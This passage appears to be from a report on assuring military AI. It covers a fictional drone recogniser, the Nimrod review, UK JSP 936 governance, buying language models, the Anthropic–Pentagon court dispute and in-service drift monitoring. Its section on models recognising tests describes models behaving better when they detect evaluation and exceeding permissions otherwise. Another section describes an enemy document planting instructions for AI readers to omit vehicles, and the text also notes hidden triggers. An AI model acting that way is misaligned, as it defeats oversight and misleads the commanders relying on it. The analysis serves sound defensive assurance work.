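A mismatch matters only if something relevant changed, so the assessor asks what changes on a farm after June. The harvest brings out combine harvesters, which are large, slow and often half hidden by dust, and which unload grain through a pipe that sticks out like a gun barrel. According to the flight log, none of the 5,100 vehicles was a combine.

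The assessor asks for a small extra trial, and the recogniser flags 6 of the 60 harvesters in it. In August, perhaps 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles, or one in 20, are harvesters, and the recogniser would flag about five of them. Even if it flagged no other civilian vehicle, only 18 of its 23 alerts (78 per cent) would be correct. The drivers of those harvesters would bear most of the risk.

A bigger sample would not have helped, since 50,000 vehicles in May and June would also have included hardly any harvesters. Recording the doubt about labels may even have made things worse, because the question was reasonable and the team answered it well, so the row looked finished. An Assurance 2.0 case would have needed a side-claim that farm traffic in May and June resembles farm traffic from April to October, which few people who know farming would have accepted.

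The quickest fix is to narrow the top claim to May and June. The team can then photograph harvesters and other seasonal machines, retrain the network and start the flight tests again.

### Other questions for the assessor

The key question in the drone example was whether the evidence covered the operating domain. The UK government's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires teams to test across the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. It also recommends that they support their claim to have tested enough, for instance by measuring how much of the domain their tests covered. It sets no figure for "enough". In the drone example, a measure based on light, terrain and concealment would have shown full coverage, because nobody had listed the farming calendar as a factor.

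Independence is hard to judge because separate teams can still share a mistake. Under the directive, a separate team does the final check with its own data. But suppose one contractor labelled both teams' pictures and marked old army lorries as civilian. The network would learn to ignore those lorries, and the final check would count each miss as a correct answer. An assessor can ask whether a single error could have affected two pieces of evidence that are treated as separate in the case.

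The assessor should ask for a list of every test the team ran, including the failures, to find out what it left out. A network that misses 20 per cent of vehicles has only a 4.4 per cent chance of passing the 30-vehicle test once. If the team runs the test up to ten times and reports the first pass, the chance rises to 36 per cent. The team may also have left out something outside the software. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that serious failures often arise between parts that each work as specified, and that analysts miss them by defining the system too narrowly. For example, a case that covers only the equipment up to the operator's screen would omit a patrol commander who has come to assume that the road is safe when the screen shows nothing.

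The assessor should also ask who gains from approval. The supplier may be paid on approval, the programme manager meets a deadline, and an outside assessor may hope for the next contract. These incentives can lead even honest people to give doubts too little attention. The army can reduce this pressure by choosing and paying the assessor itself and having the report go straight to the risk owner. It can also ask the people who wrote the case which result would have made them withdraw it. If they cannot name one, they have not treated the claim as one that could be false.

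### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct, and that the danger came from design changes made decades earlier. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a competent one would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

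The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was already safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as a matter of producing documents. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete in 2004, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company had not made this clear to its customer. The project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read them.

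An assessor could have stopped this without understanding fuel systems, just by counting the hazards marked "open". The adviser was formally independent, but independence does little good without the time and the duty to read the case. The most relevant lesson for AI is that everyone had reached the conclusion beforehand. People will be tempted to make the same assumption about a recogniser that has flown for a year without a known wrongful alert, particularly when nobody on the ground can report its mistakes.

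Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate. Operators would write their own instead of routinely hiring contractors. The 34 items of evidence in AMLAS are helpful, but they could make a case longer and harder to understand than he recommended. A risk owner could read the drone's four-row table in five minutes and challenge it, and the supporting files should be available separately for those who need them.

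### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

We can't tell from Nimrod alone whether the method or the people failed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the method is partly to blame, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complained that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or advice on writing them and did not test whether safety cases work.

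In a 2017 report for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill looked for such tests. They surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and grouped the results under seven claimed benefits, with the evidence for and against each. Practitioners' experience is useful, but it cannot show what they would have decided without an assurance case.

Other research has looked for flaws in the arguments. In 2006 William Greenwell and three colleagues compiled a list of common fallacies, drawing partly on safety arguments from real projects. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that proposed methods for calculating the overall confidence in a case could give implausible results. If a case depends on 20 sub-claims, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. But sub-claims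 are seldom independent, and errors range from trivial to fatal, so no simple formula gives the right overall confidence.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports a more recent trial of a framework for outside assessors of AI. Early results suggest that professionals could learn the framework and that it revealed risks. The results also point to incentives and limited resources as continuing problems. The trial tested whether the assurance process was usable, and did not compare decisions made with and without an assurance case.

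Advocates have two good replies. The first is that requiring authors to record defeaters directly answers Leveson's point about bias, because it makes them attack their own claims, although they can comply by listing doubts they already know how to answer. The second is that every approval rests on an argument, whether or not anyone writes it down. Holloway worked out the unstated argument behind DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Aviation can leave that argument unstated because decades of flying with the standard support it. Machine learning in defence has no comparable record, so it has a greater need for a written case, even though the evidence that written cases improve decisions is thin.

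An army could strengthen that evidence cheaply by planting one flaw in each of a set of realistic cases, then giving some assessors the full case and others the same evidence without the argument. If the argument raised the share of flaws found from 50 to 70 per cent, about 93 reviews in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The army would also learn which assessors miss the planted flaws.

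### How defence institutions manage

Under JSP 936, each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have suitable assurance. The organisation's executive board sends the ministry's Second Permanent Under-Secretary an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence. When a system moves from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk.

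The 17 organisations' officers have to make sure that somebody competent carries out system-level assurance. In *Laying the Groundwork*, MOD explains that they are not responsible for that assurance themselves and do not test or certify anything. JSP 936 recommends but does not require an ethics manager and an independent means of ethics assurance for large or risky projects, and a safety or quality manager may serve as the ethics manager. The drone's contract should therefore name the person who will read the assurance case and who has the authority to reject it.

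The same report, which draws on the officers' statements, concludes that governance keeps pace with the use of AI and that over half the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Such statements can show what the organisations have set up and what they are willing to admit. They are poor evidence that the arrangements work, because the officers are describing their own performance and the published summary does not give the number of systems rejected. The summary's admissions are more convincing. All the statements identify a shortage of qualified and experienced people as the biggest challenge.

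Outside researchers heard much the same in 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which also reviewed the available guidance, reports that interviewees found "pockets of excellence" in defence's general safety and performance testing but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". One said colleagues see assurance as standing still while others deliver. Some people regard it as box-ticking or assume that anything the ministry buys must already have passed, which is uncomfortably similar to the attitude behind the Nimrod safety case.

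Interviewees also criticised suppliers for assessing their own safety claims. Buyers often do not know what evidence they could ask for, and no scheme certifies the assessors they might hire. One official suggested a sensible division of work, in which the government sets the criteria, companies build and assure to them, and the government checks the result. Fifteen interviews can show which problems insiders recognise, and why, but not how common those problems are. Some interviewees sell assurance, and the study's purpose was to help that market grow, so its case for buying more outside help deserves some caution. The evidence for a skills shortage is stronger, because the ministry reports it too.

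A third method is to study the rules themselves. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, reviews the requirements of JSP 936 Part 1 and identifies eight areas that teams will find hard to apply. One is judging whether a team's evidence and argument are adequate. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written summary, also lists managing evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow treat the directive as a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisational skills. Studying the rules can reveal requirements that two competent teams would interpret differently, but not how often that happens or whether teams have found ways round it. The drone shows why it is hard to judge whether evidence is adequate. The evidence from May and June did not meet the directive's requirement to test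 across the whole operating domain, but a team that had not thought of the harvest could honestly believe that it did.

American programmes face a similar gap between general rules and specific evidence. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting system. It rates the coverage of AI testing as explicit, but only because the Pentagon's AI office has issued supplementary guidance. A programme that followed only the core testing rules would miss much of what it needs. A hypothetical case can reveal such gaps in the written rules, but a real programme might fill them or ignore the guidance altogether.

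Kapusta and colleagues, several of whom work in that AI office, propose a framework for combining the separate reviews. They describe how security testers may approve a robot's software while a safety board approves its mechanical parts, and neither considers whether a printed pattern could make the robot move dangerously. A single assurance case would put both sets of evidence under one claim. The process has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. In the first, the team agrees who will review the case and how they will decide whether to accept it. Agreeing this before the results arrive makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

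Kapusta and colleagues expect clear requirements to speed up approval, but they report no trial of their design and acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can use it. The framework doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk or who should fill each role. It defines a system as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. That definition needs attention, because the Nimrod's stakeholders met both conditions. The framework's separate definition of assurance does require grounds for that confidence, so the remedy is to make acceptance depend on those grounds, with a named reviewer who has read the evidence and recorded at least one serious attempt to defeat the claim.

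## Approving general-purpose models from outside suppliers

The drone's own team produced the evidence for its assurance case, but an army that buys a language model has to judge a supplier's work and sees little of it. In another invented example, the fictional brigade wants a model to read about 60 patrol reports and drone sightings each evening and draft a one-page intelligence summary. The supplier built the model for almost any task involving text, so it also writes software and answers customers' complaints. Such a model is called an agent when it carries out a task in several steps by operating other programs, such as a search engine or a messaging system.

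The UK Ministry of Defence already uses models of this kind on wargame results, reconnaissance data and questions about procurement policy, according to Lee (2026) in *Defence AI*. Lee works for an AI security company and gives no test results, so his article does not show how well the models perform. JSP 936 exempts common office tools if their output carries little risk, but it covers decision support, including the evening summary. Pollard (2025), a defence minister, confirmed in *Defence* that bought-in AI must meet the same standards as AI the ministry develops itself.

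### Where the earlier steps run into trouble

The recogniser's hazard analysis started from a single function, drawing boxes around vehicles. A general-purpose model can write about any subject, so nobody can list everything that could go wrong with it. Its errors are also harder to notice, because a false sentence can be as well written as a true one. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that credible but incorrect text may lead people to make poor decisions.

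A language model's operating domain is just as hard to define, because it would include every document that anyone might give the model. The recogniser's operating domain has only 720 combinations of conditions.

Most of the training data is hidden from the buyer. JSP 936 requires the buyer to record where data came from, which is hardly possible if the model learned from a large part of the internet, particularly if the supplier treats its sources as a trade secret. The buyer cannot rule out poisoned data, or tell whether the model scored well on a published test because the answers were in its training data. The brigade should record the missing data history as a known risk.

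Finally, a supplier that runs the model on its own computers can replace it overnight. The brigade would then be using a model it had never tested, possibly under the same name.

CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, found that government organisations often understand third-party AI less well than industry does, and that suppliers need stronger incentives to be open about it. The buyer's procedure has to make up for both problems.

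### Narrowing the use

The brigade's best first step is to approve the model for one specific use rather than as a general-purpose tool. That use could be drafting an English summary of the past 24 hours' reports from the brigade's own area. The model would not recommend targets or courses of action, and an intelligence officer would check each draft before anyone else read it. The hazard analysis can then start from a defined function, whose worst errors are fairly easy to name, such as inventing a sighting, leaving out a minefield or putting a real truck in the wrong village.

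Models approved for a narrow use tend to be given wider ones. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, describes how programmes add users and data sources until the supplier worries that use is going beyond the original limits, even though both sides are acting in good faith. Public procurement rules often limit changes to a contract after its award, so the brigade should price likely extensions at the start. It should still approve each extension separately, because tests of the model's summaries do not support using it to advise a planner on which bridge to attack.

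### Model cards, system cards and their gaps

The UK's Defence AI Centre has published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* that shows suppliers what evidence the Ministry of Defence expects. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* explains the handbook's main documents. A model card is a short, regularly updated record of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card covers the wider system in which the model runs, and a data card describes the data. The handbook's legal and ethical material was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

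AI companies use "system card" differently, to mean a long report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. A supplier's report can't cover the brigade's own reports, its staff or the program that passes text to the model, so the brigade has to write its own system card, using the supplier's as one source.

The supplier's documents should answer questions that could change the decision:

- Which exact version do the results describe?
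- What did the supplier test, and which tests did the model fail?
- Which filters can block or alter an answer?
- Which other companies' models, data and software does the product contain?

The question about filters has already come up at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A brigade that reports on chemical weapons could have the same problem, and should check before it depends on the model.

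For the last question, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* describes an AI bill of materials, a parts list that includes the origins of data sets and the settings used in training. JSP 936 requires suppliers that use third-party software to argue convincingly that the software has not undermined confidence in the product. A certificate from the software's developer without supporting results should not satisfy that requirement.

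### Testing on the buyer's own tasks

Public benchmarks can help a buyer choose candidates, but the brigade needs to test them on its own reports. It could have the model summarise the reports from each of several past evenings, and ask two officers to compare every statement with the originals. The officers should also list important facts the summary left out, such as the location of a minefield, because a summary can omit these even when every sentence in it is accurate.

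Small error rates add up over a page. If a summary contains 40 statements and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

so nearly one summary in five contains an error. To bring that down to one in 20, the model could get only about one statement in 780 wrong. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 summaries in a row without an error. They should come from 59 different evenings, since summarising one evening 59 times mainly measures how much the model's answers vary. That variation is worth a separate test, because the same reports can produce different summaries.

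For American buyers, the supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office includes a 2024 test strategy framework and a guide to AI testing. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* finds that the core software rules cover training data, model traceability, retraining and declining performance weakly or not at all. A programme should state in its test plan which supplements it will follow. Otherwise, the supplier may reasonably assume that only the core rules apply.

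#### What the AI Model Arena can add

The ministry also has a shared testing service. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, from November 2025, describes a pilot platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The platform is meant for early selection, before the chosen models are tested more fully. It could help a new purchasing route for software and AI meet its three-month target, since a small team could not otherwise compare many suppliers in that time.

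The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* shows how the Arena works. The competition, announced in September 2026, sought object detectors for autonomous drones. The first stage, scheduled for 16 September to 11 October, judged suppliers on how their models performed instead of on written proposals. A second stage, to 30 October, was to bring suppliers closer to military users and more representative data. Further development was due in early 2027. A supplier of the drone's recogniser could have entered, but the competition did not cover language models.

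Picking the best of many models also inflates the winning score. Suppose 100 models each have a true detection rate of 90 per cent and are tested on the same 500 vehicles. If their mistakes are unrelated, the top one will score about 93 per cent by luck. The buyer should therefore retest the winner on new pictures.

*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds that the Arena is not permanently established, has no published forward plan, and has no defined way for its results to feed into later assurance. A good Arena result justifies further testing of a model, but the brigade should not treat it as approval.

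#### Evidence from simulated crises

Research on language models as military advisers supports keeping recommendations out of the brigade's approved use. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others, so a headquarters that changed supplier could get more aggressive advice on the same question. The models also tended to recommend less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

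Kenneth Payne tested longer decisions in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by having three models play opposing national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to give way.

These results show that fluent strategic reasoning is poor evidence of restraint, and that a buyer has to test a model's recommendations separately from its summaries. They do not mean that a model advising a real commander would recommend a nuclear strike 95 per cent of the time, because the games set models against each other, with no human staff to reject a plan, and their rules may have encouraged escalation. Neither study measured how accurately models summarise reports.

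### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts later behaviour only if the model responds to it as it would to real work. Test cases often have telltale features, such as invented place names, unusually tidy reports or an implausibly easy chance to misbehave. A model may have learned to respond differently when they are present. Training may have caused this by rewarding good conduct in situations that looked like tests, without the model having any intention to deceive.

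AI companies have reported such behaviour themselves. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said the model recognised many of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and generally behaved unusually well when it did.

Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 1 per cent of the cases it recognises as tests and 10 per cent of all others. If it recognises 80 per cent of the brigade's test cases, the measured rate is

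0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

although the rate in real use is 10 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

The effect is probably smaller for the accuracy of summaries than for conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions. The brigade can reduce it by testing with real past reports, including their spelling mistakes and missing times. It can then run the model alongside its officers for a month without using the output and compare the error rates, treating a large gap as a warning. Finding no mention of a test in the model's output would prove little, because a model can respond to a feature without mentioning it.

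### Restricting tools and fixing the version

Some safeguards should work regardless of how the model behaves. The brigade's model only needs to read one folder of reports and write one draft, so it does not need internet access, permission to send messages or a password for the artillery system. Instructing the model not to send messages is a weak safeguard, because it may fail to follow the instruction. Giving it no connection to the messaging system is much stronger.

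Even a model that only writes summaries can be manipulated, because an enemy may have written some of the text it reads. A captured document could contain an instruction for AI systems to leave out vehicles near the bridge. The model might follow it, because language models do not reliably separate the material they process from the instructions they should follow. If the model has no outside connections, the worst result is a misleading draft.

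The officer checking the draft needs a way to catch that too. Each statement could link to its source report, and a simple program could reject links to reports that do not exist. It could also list reports the summary never cites, which would help the officer find the missing vehicles. JSP 936 recommends identifying other sources of information where AI advises an operator, and having a subject expert check output that supports important or risky decisions. It also requires a notice on the finished page that AI helped produce it.

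The brigade should also keep the version it tested unchanged, including the weights, standing instructions, filters, search software and settings, because a change to any of these can alter the answers. If the supplier runs the model, the contract should guarantee access to the approved version for a stated period. If the brigade runs the model on its own computers, it can check that the files have not changed. Any replacement needs approval before use.

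### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's limits on the use of its model led to a court dispute in 2026. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, had used a version of Anthropic's Claude built for national security. The contract prohibited using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most other restrictions but kept those two.

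| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation |
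| 27 August | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the Washington court to rehear the case |

The supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, so the September ruling did not overturn the August one.

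The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, and that there was no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result under a 2018 procurement security law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration as a national security risk.

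Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided the request by 20 November, so the September ruling stands for now. Morse expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

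#### The supplier's limits as a safeguard

Anthropic defended its limits on Claude's use partly on reliability grounds. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not dependably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that its proposals were based on knowledge of the model's failure modes. On this view, a prohibited use resembles a limit of a system's operating domain, which a buyer would normally want the maker to disclose.

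The surveillance limit rests only partly on a technical concern, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. Anthropic also believed that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A supplier's knowledge of its model carries less weight on that second point, which is about what the law should allow.

The Pentagon replied that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty. As an example, a Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond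 its usage policy. Even so, having to rely on a phone call during an operation would be bad for both sides.

#### The supplier's influence as a risk

The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In the California case, the evidence did not support this for models already in use. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model or read the department's prompts, and the usage policy was purely contractual. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which left its claim that it could not trust the company.

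The next version of a model poses a harder question. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the Washington ruling, said in May that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or its successor, because AI would be "totally different" in three months. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

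The California record contains a partial answer to Katsas. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. But tests can miss a hidden trigger, or behaviour that changes when a model detects that it is being tested. This is true of models from every supplier, including one that accepts all lawful uses. Removing the limits on use would give the Pentagon more legal freedom but would not reveal anything about a model's weights.

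### What to put in the contract

The dispute combined two problems that need different contract clauses. One is disagreement about how the model may be used, which requires a clear scope agreed before anyone depends on the model. The other is the supplier's influence over the model, which requires technical separation, independent tests and a way to replace the product.

Standard British defence contracts do not fully cover either. CSIS reports that the intellectual property terms in these contracts were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data or model weights. It recommends standard clauses on rights to these assets, copies held by a neutral third party, notice before withdrawal, and tools for switching suppliers. The brigade's contract might include the following.

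| Risk | Clause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A dispute over permitted uses | A list of allowed and excluded uses, with exceptions settled before an operation | Both sides work through ten planned uses before signing |
| The supplier changes or withdraws the model | A fixed version and 12 months' notice | Compare the files and settings with the approved ones |
| The supplier can see or alter the model | No remote access, and a full list of filters and logs | Disconnect the system and confirm that it still works |
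| The supplier fails or refuses to continue | A copy of the weights and running software with a third party | Restore the copy once a year |
| A hidden foreign dependency | Disclosure of upstream models and hosting countries, at award and after changes | Legal and export-control review |
| The supplier trains on the brigade's data | No training on its reports, corrections or test cases | A right to audit, since tests alone cannot prove compliance |

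The last clause also keeps the tests valid, because a model trained on the brigade's test cases could pass by learning the answers. The brigade should own those cases and every officer's corrections so it can use them to test another supplier's model.

These clauses have limits. A company whose main asset is its weights may refuse to give a copy to a third party, or charge heavily for it, and a contract cannot override a government. After the American designation, Pentagon offices had at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A British buyer also faces the risk that a foreign government will order a supplier to stop. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* illustrates this risk with a shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5. JSP 936 recommends checking whether foreign export controls would stop the ministry from maintaining, changing or operating an AI system.

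A single brigade has little bargaining power over a large AI company, so the ministry should negotiate the main terms once for all its buyers, as CSIS suggests. Even a large buyer may not get all the terms it wants. The Pentagon had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and still could not get the terms it wanted. The brigade should therefore test a second model before it needs one, and have its officers write the summary by hand often enough to stay good at it.

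## Monitoring and reapproving the system in service

An approval covers one version of a system in one set of conditions, and either can change once the system is in service. Suppose the risk owner approved version 4.2 of the fictional drone's recogniser for farmland in May and June. If a hot spring brings the harvest forward by three weeks, the drone will fly over combine harvesters before the approval expires, even though the software has not changed.

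The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor the operating environment and the system's performance, and lets them decide what rate is appropriate. A weekly check is enough for a system that observes crops, but not for one that observes an enemy who can change its camouflage overnight. CSIS recommends that contracts ring-fence money for monitoring and retraining, because otherwise teams start treating the work as optional and the system gets worse without anyone noticing.

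### What to track

Operating conditions are the easiest to track, because the instruments that enforce the drone's operating domain also record how much of each flight takes place near that domain's limits. They cannot record a factor that nobody listed, such as the harvest, so operators need a simple way to report anything on the ground that looks new.

Performance is harder to track because the correct answer may arrive weeks late or never. Suppose the drone raises 200 alerts in a week, and patrols or other sources later establish that 54 were correct and 6 were wrong. That is 90 per cent of the 60 alerts with known answers, but the share of all 200 that were correct could be anything from 27 per cent (54 of 200) to 97 per cent (194 of 200). The 60 would give a fair estimate if they were a random sample, but patrols go where commanders need them. The team should therefore pick some alerts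 at random each week and make sure that somebody finds out whether they were correct. It should also record each result under the date of the flight, or an old network's errors will be attributed to its replacement.

To find the vehicles that the recogniser missed, people have to search recorded video without seeing its boxes, because following up alerts does not reveal them. Version 4.2 missed 4 per cent of military vehicles in its tests. Suppose the searchers find 50 military vehicles, and the team raises an alarm if the recogniser missed six or more of them. If the miss rate were still 4 per cent, the team would raise a false alarm in just over 1 per cent of such samples. It would detect a rise to 20 per cent about 95 times in 100. If 20 in every 1,000 vehicles are military, the searchers need to go through about 2,500 vehicles, or two and a half hours of flying.

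The team should also count how often operators reject the recogniser's alerts. If about 9 per cent of alerts are wrong, as the specification allows, careful operators will reject about 9 in 100. A rise to 25 in 100 suggests that the recogniser is getting worse. A fall to 1 in 100 might mean that it has improved or that the operators have stopped checking. To find out which, the team must recheck some of the alerts that operators accepted.

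A near miss is an error that a safeguard stopped before it did harm. If the operator and then the second source each catch 90 per cent of the wrong alerts that reach them, the second source should stop about 9 of every 100 wrong alerts. If it starts stopping 45, the operator is catching only half. A team that counted only wrongful strikes would take much longer to notice the change, because there are so few.

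### Measuring drift

Performance drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those of the training and tests. When correct answers are slow to arrive, the team can look for changes in the recogniser's output instead. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (*Q* − *P*) ln(*Q*/*P*)

*P* is the share of boxes in each band of confidence scores during the tests, and *Q* is the share now. The index is zero if the shares have not changed. These drone figures are invented.

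| Confidence score | Share in tests | Share this week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.60 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 0.60–0.75 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 0.75–0.90 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 40% | 20% | 0.139 |

The total is about 0.25. To decide whether that should trigger an alarm, the team can draw 1,000 random groups of whole flights from its test records, each with about 200 boxes, and calculate the index for each group. If it sets the threshold at the value that only 20 groups exceed, weekly checks will produce about one false alarm a year. The threshold would be about 0.05 if the 200 boxes were independent. Boxes from the same flight tend to have similar scores, so the real threshold will be higher, but probably still well below 0.25. The team should also replay flights made in mist or over unfamiliar netting to see whether the alarm goes off.

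An alarm is a reason to examine some frames before deciding whether to retrain, because a misty week can lower the scores without making the boxes wrong. CSIS suggests that contracts name the person who makes the retraining decision and list the events that prompt it, such as drift, operators' incident reports or a change in the operating environment.

A serious weakness of the index is that it leaves out any truck the recogniser misses completely, because that truck gets no box and therefore no score. As a result, very good enemy camouflage may not change the index at all.

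### The overnight camouflage case

The European Defence Agency gives the example of an enemy that covers its missile batteries with vegetation overnight, so the air force has to retrain a fighter aircraft's recognition system before the next mission. The agency says that armed forces and approval authorities need to invent a process that is quicker than repeating the whole development cycle and that weighs the safety of the system and its users against the needs of the mission. It recommends testing each update in a controlled environment before introducing it gradually into live missions, but it does not specify the tests or the pass marks.

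The example also leaves out how the air force learns about the camouflage. A missed battery raises no alert, so the news has to come from somewhere else, such as a radar signal, a satellite picture or the loss of an aircraft. After that, the night might go like this:

1. At 20:00 an analyst identifies the covered batteries. The commander immediately warns crews that an empty screen does not mean a safe route.
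2. By 22:00 staff have labelled 60 pictures of covered batteries. They set 30 aside for testing, and developers add synthetic pictures to the other 30.
3. By 01:00 the developers have trained a new network, starting from the current one.
4. By 04:00 a separate team has run both networks on the 30 new pictures and on the archive of old ones.
5. At 04:30 a named person decides whether the new network may fly, and under what restrictions.
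6. By 05:30 technicians have loaded it and checked that the aircraft's computer draws the same boxes as the test computer.

If the old network finds 3 of the 30 covered batteries and the new one finds 24, the update clearly helps. But with so few pictures, the air force can be 95 per cent confident only that the new network misses fewer than about 36 per cent of such batteries, so crews should still not rely on an empty screen to mean that no battery is present.

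### Why a better average can hide new failures

Suppose the archive holds 5,000 pictures of batteries. The old network found the battery in 95 per cent of them and the new one finds it in 96 per cent. Comparing the results picture by picture could still show that the new network misses some batteries the old one found.

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 4,550 | 200 |
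| Old network wrong | 250 | 0 |

The new network corrects all 250 of the old network's errors but fails on 200 pictures that the old one handled correctly. The averages show only the net gain of 50, so they would be the same if the new network had corrected 50 errors and introduced none.

New failures are particularly dangerous because crews have learned where they can rely on the recogniser, and it used to get these 200 cases right. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to involve users in testing after retraining, which gives crews a chance to learn about such changes before a mission.

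Retraining can cause a network to lose an old skill, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. In the camouflage case, the network might learn to treat foliage as the sign of a battery and stop recognising batteries without it. The enemy could then avoid detection by removing the branches.

Regression testing is the main protection against updates that break cases the system used to get right. The team runs the old and new versions on the same cases, lists every case in which a correct answer has become wrong, and sorts the list by condition and type of vehicle. It should set the pass marks in advance. It might allow no new failures on a short list of critical pictures, such as uncovered batteries and ambulances, and limit new failures in every other group. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an update breaks fewer than 1 per cent of the cases that used to work in a group, the team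 needs 299 such cases with no new failure. Developers must not train on the test pictures.

If the aircraft's computer has enough capacity, it could run both networks and show every box that either one draws. In this example, the two together would find the battery in all 5,000 pictures, but they would also show both networks' false alarms. That is acceptable when a false alarm means a detour around a harmless lorry, but not when it might mean a strike on one.

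### Three routes to reapproval

| Route | What it saves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full recertification | Nothing, since the team repeats all the tests and the full approval | The army flies a network with a known fault for weeks, or flies without one |
| Changes approved in advance within set limits | The wait for a decision, but not the agreed tests | An update passes every agreed test and fails in a way nobody thought to test |
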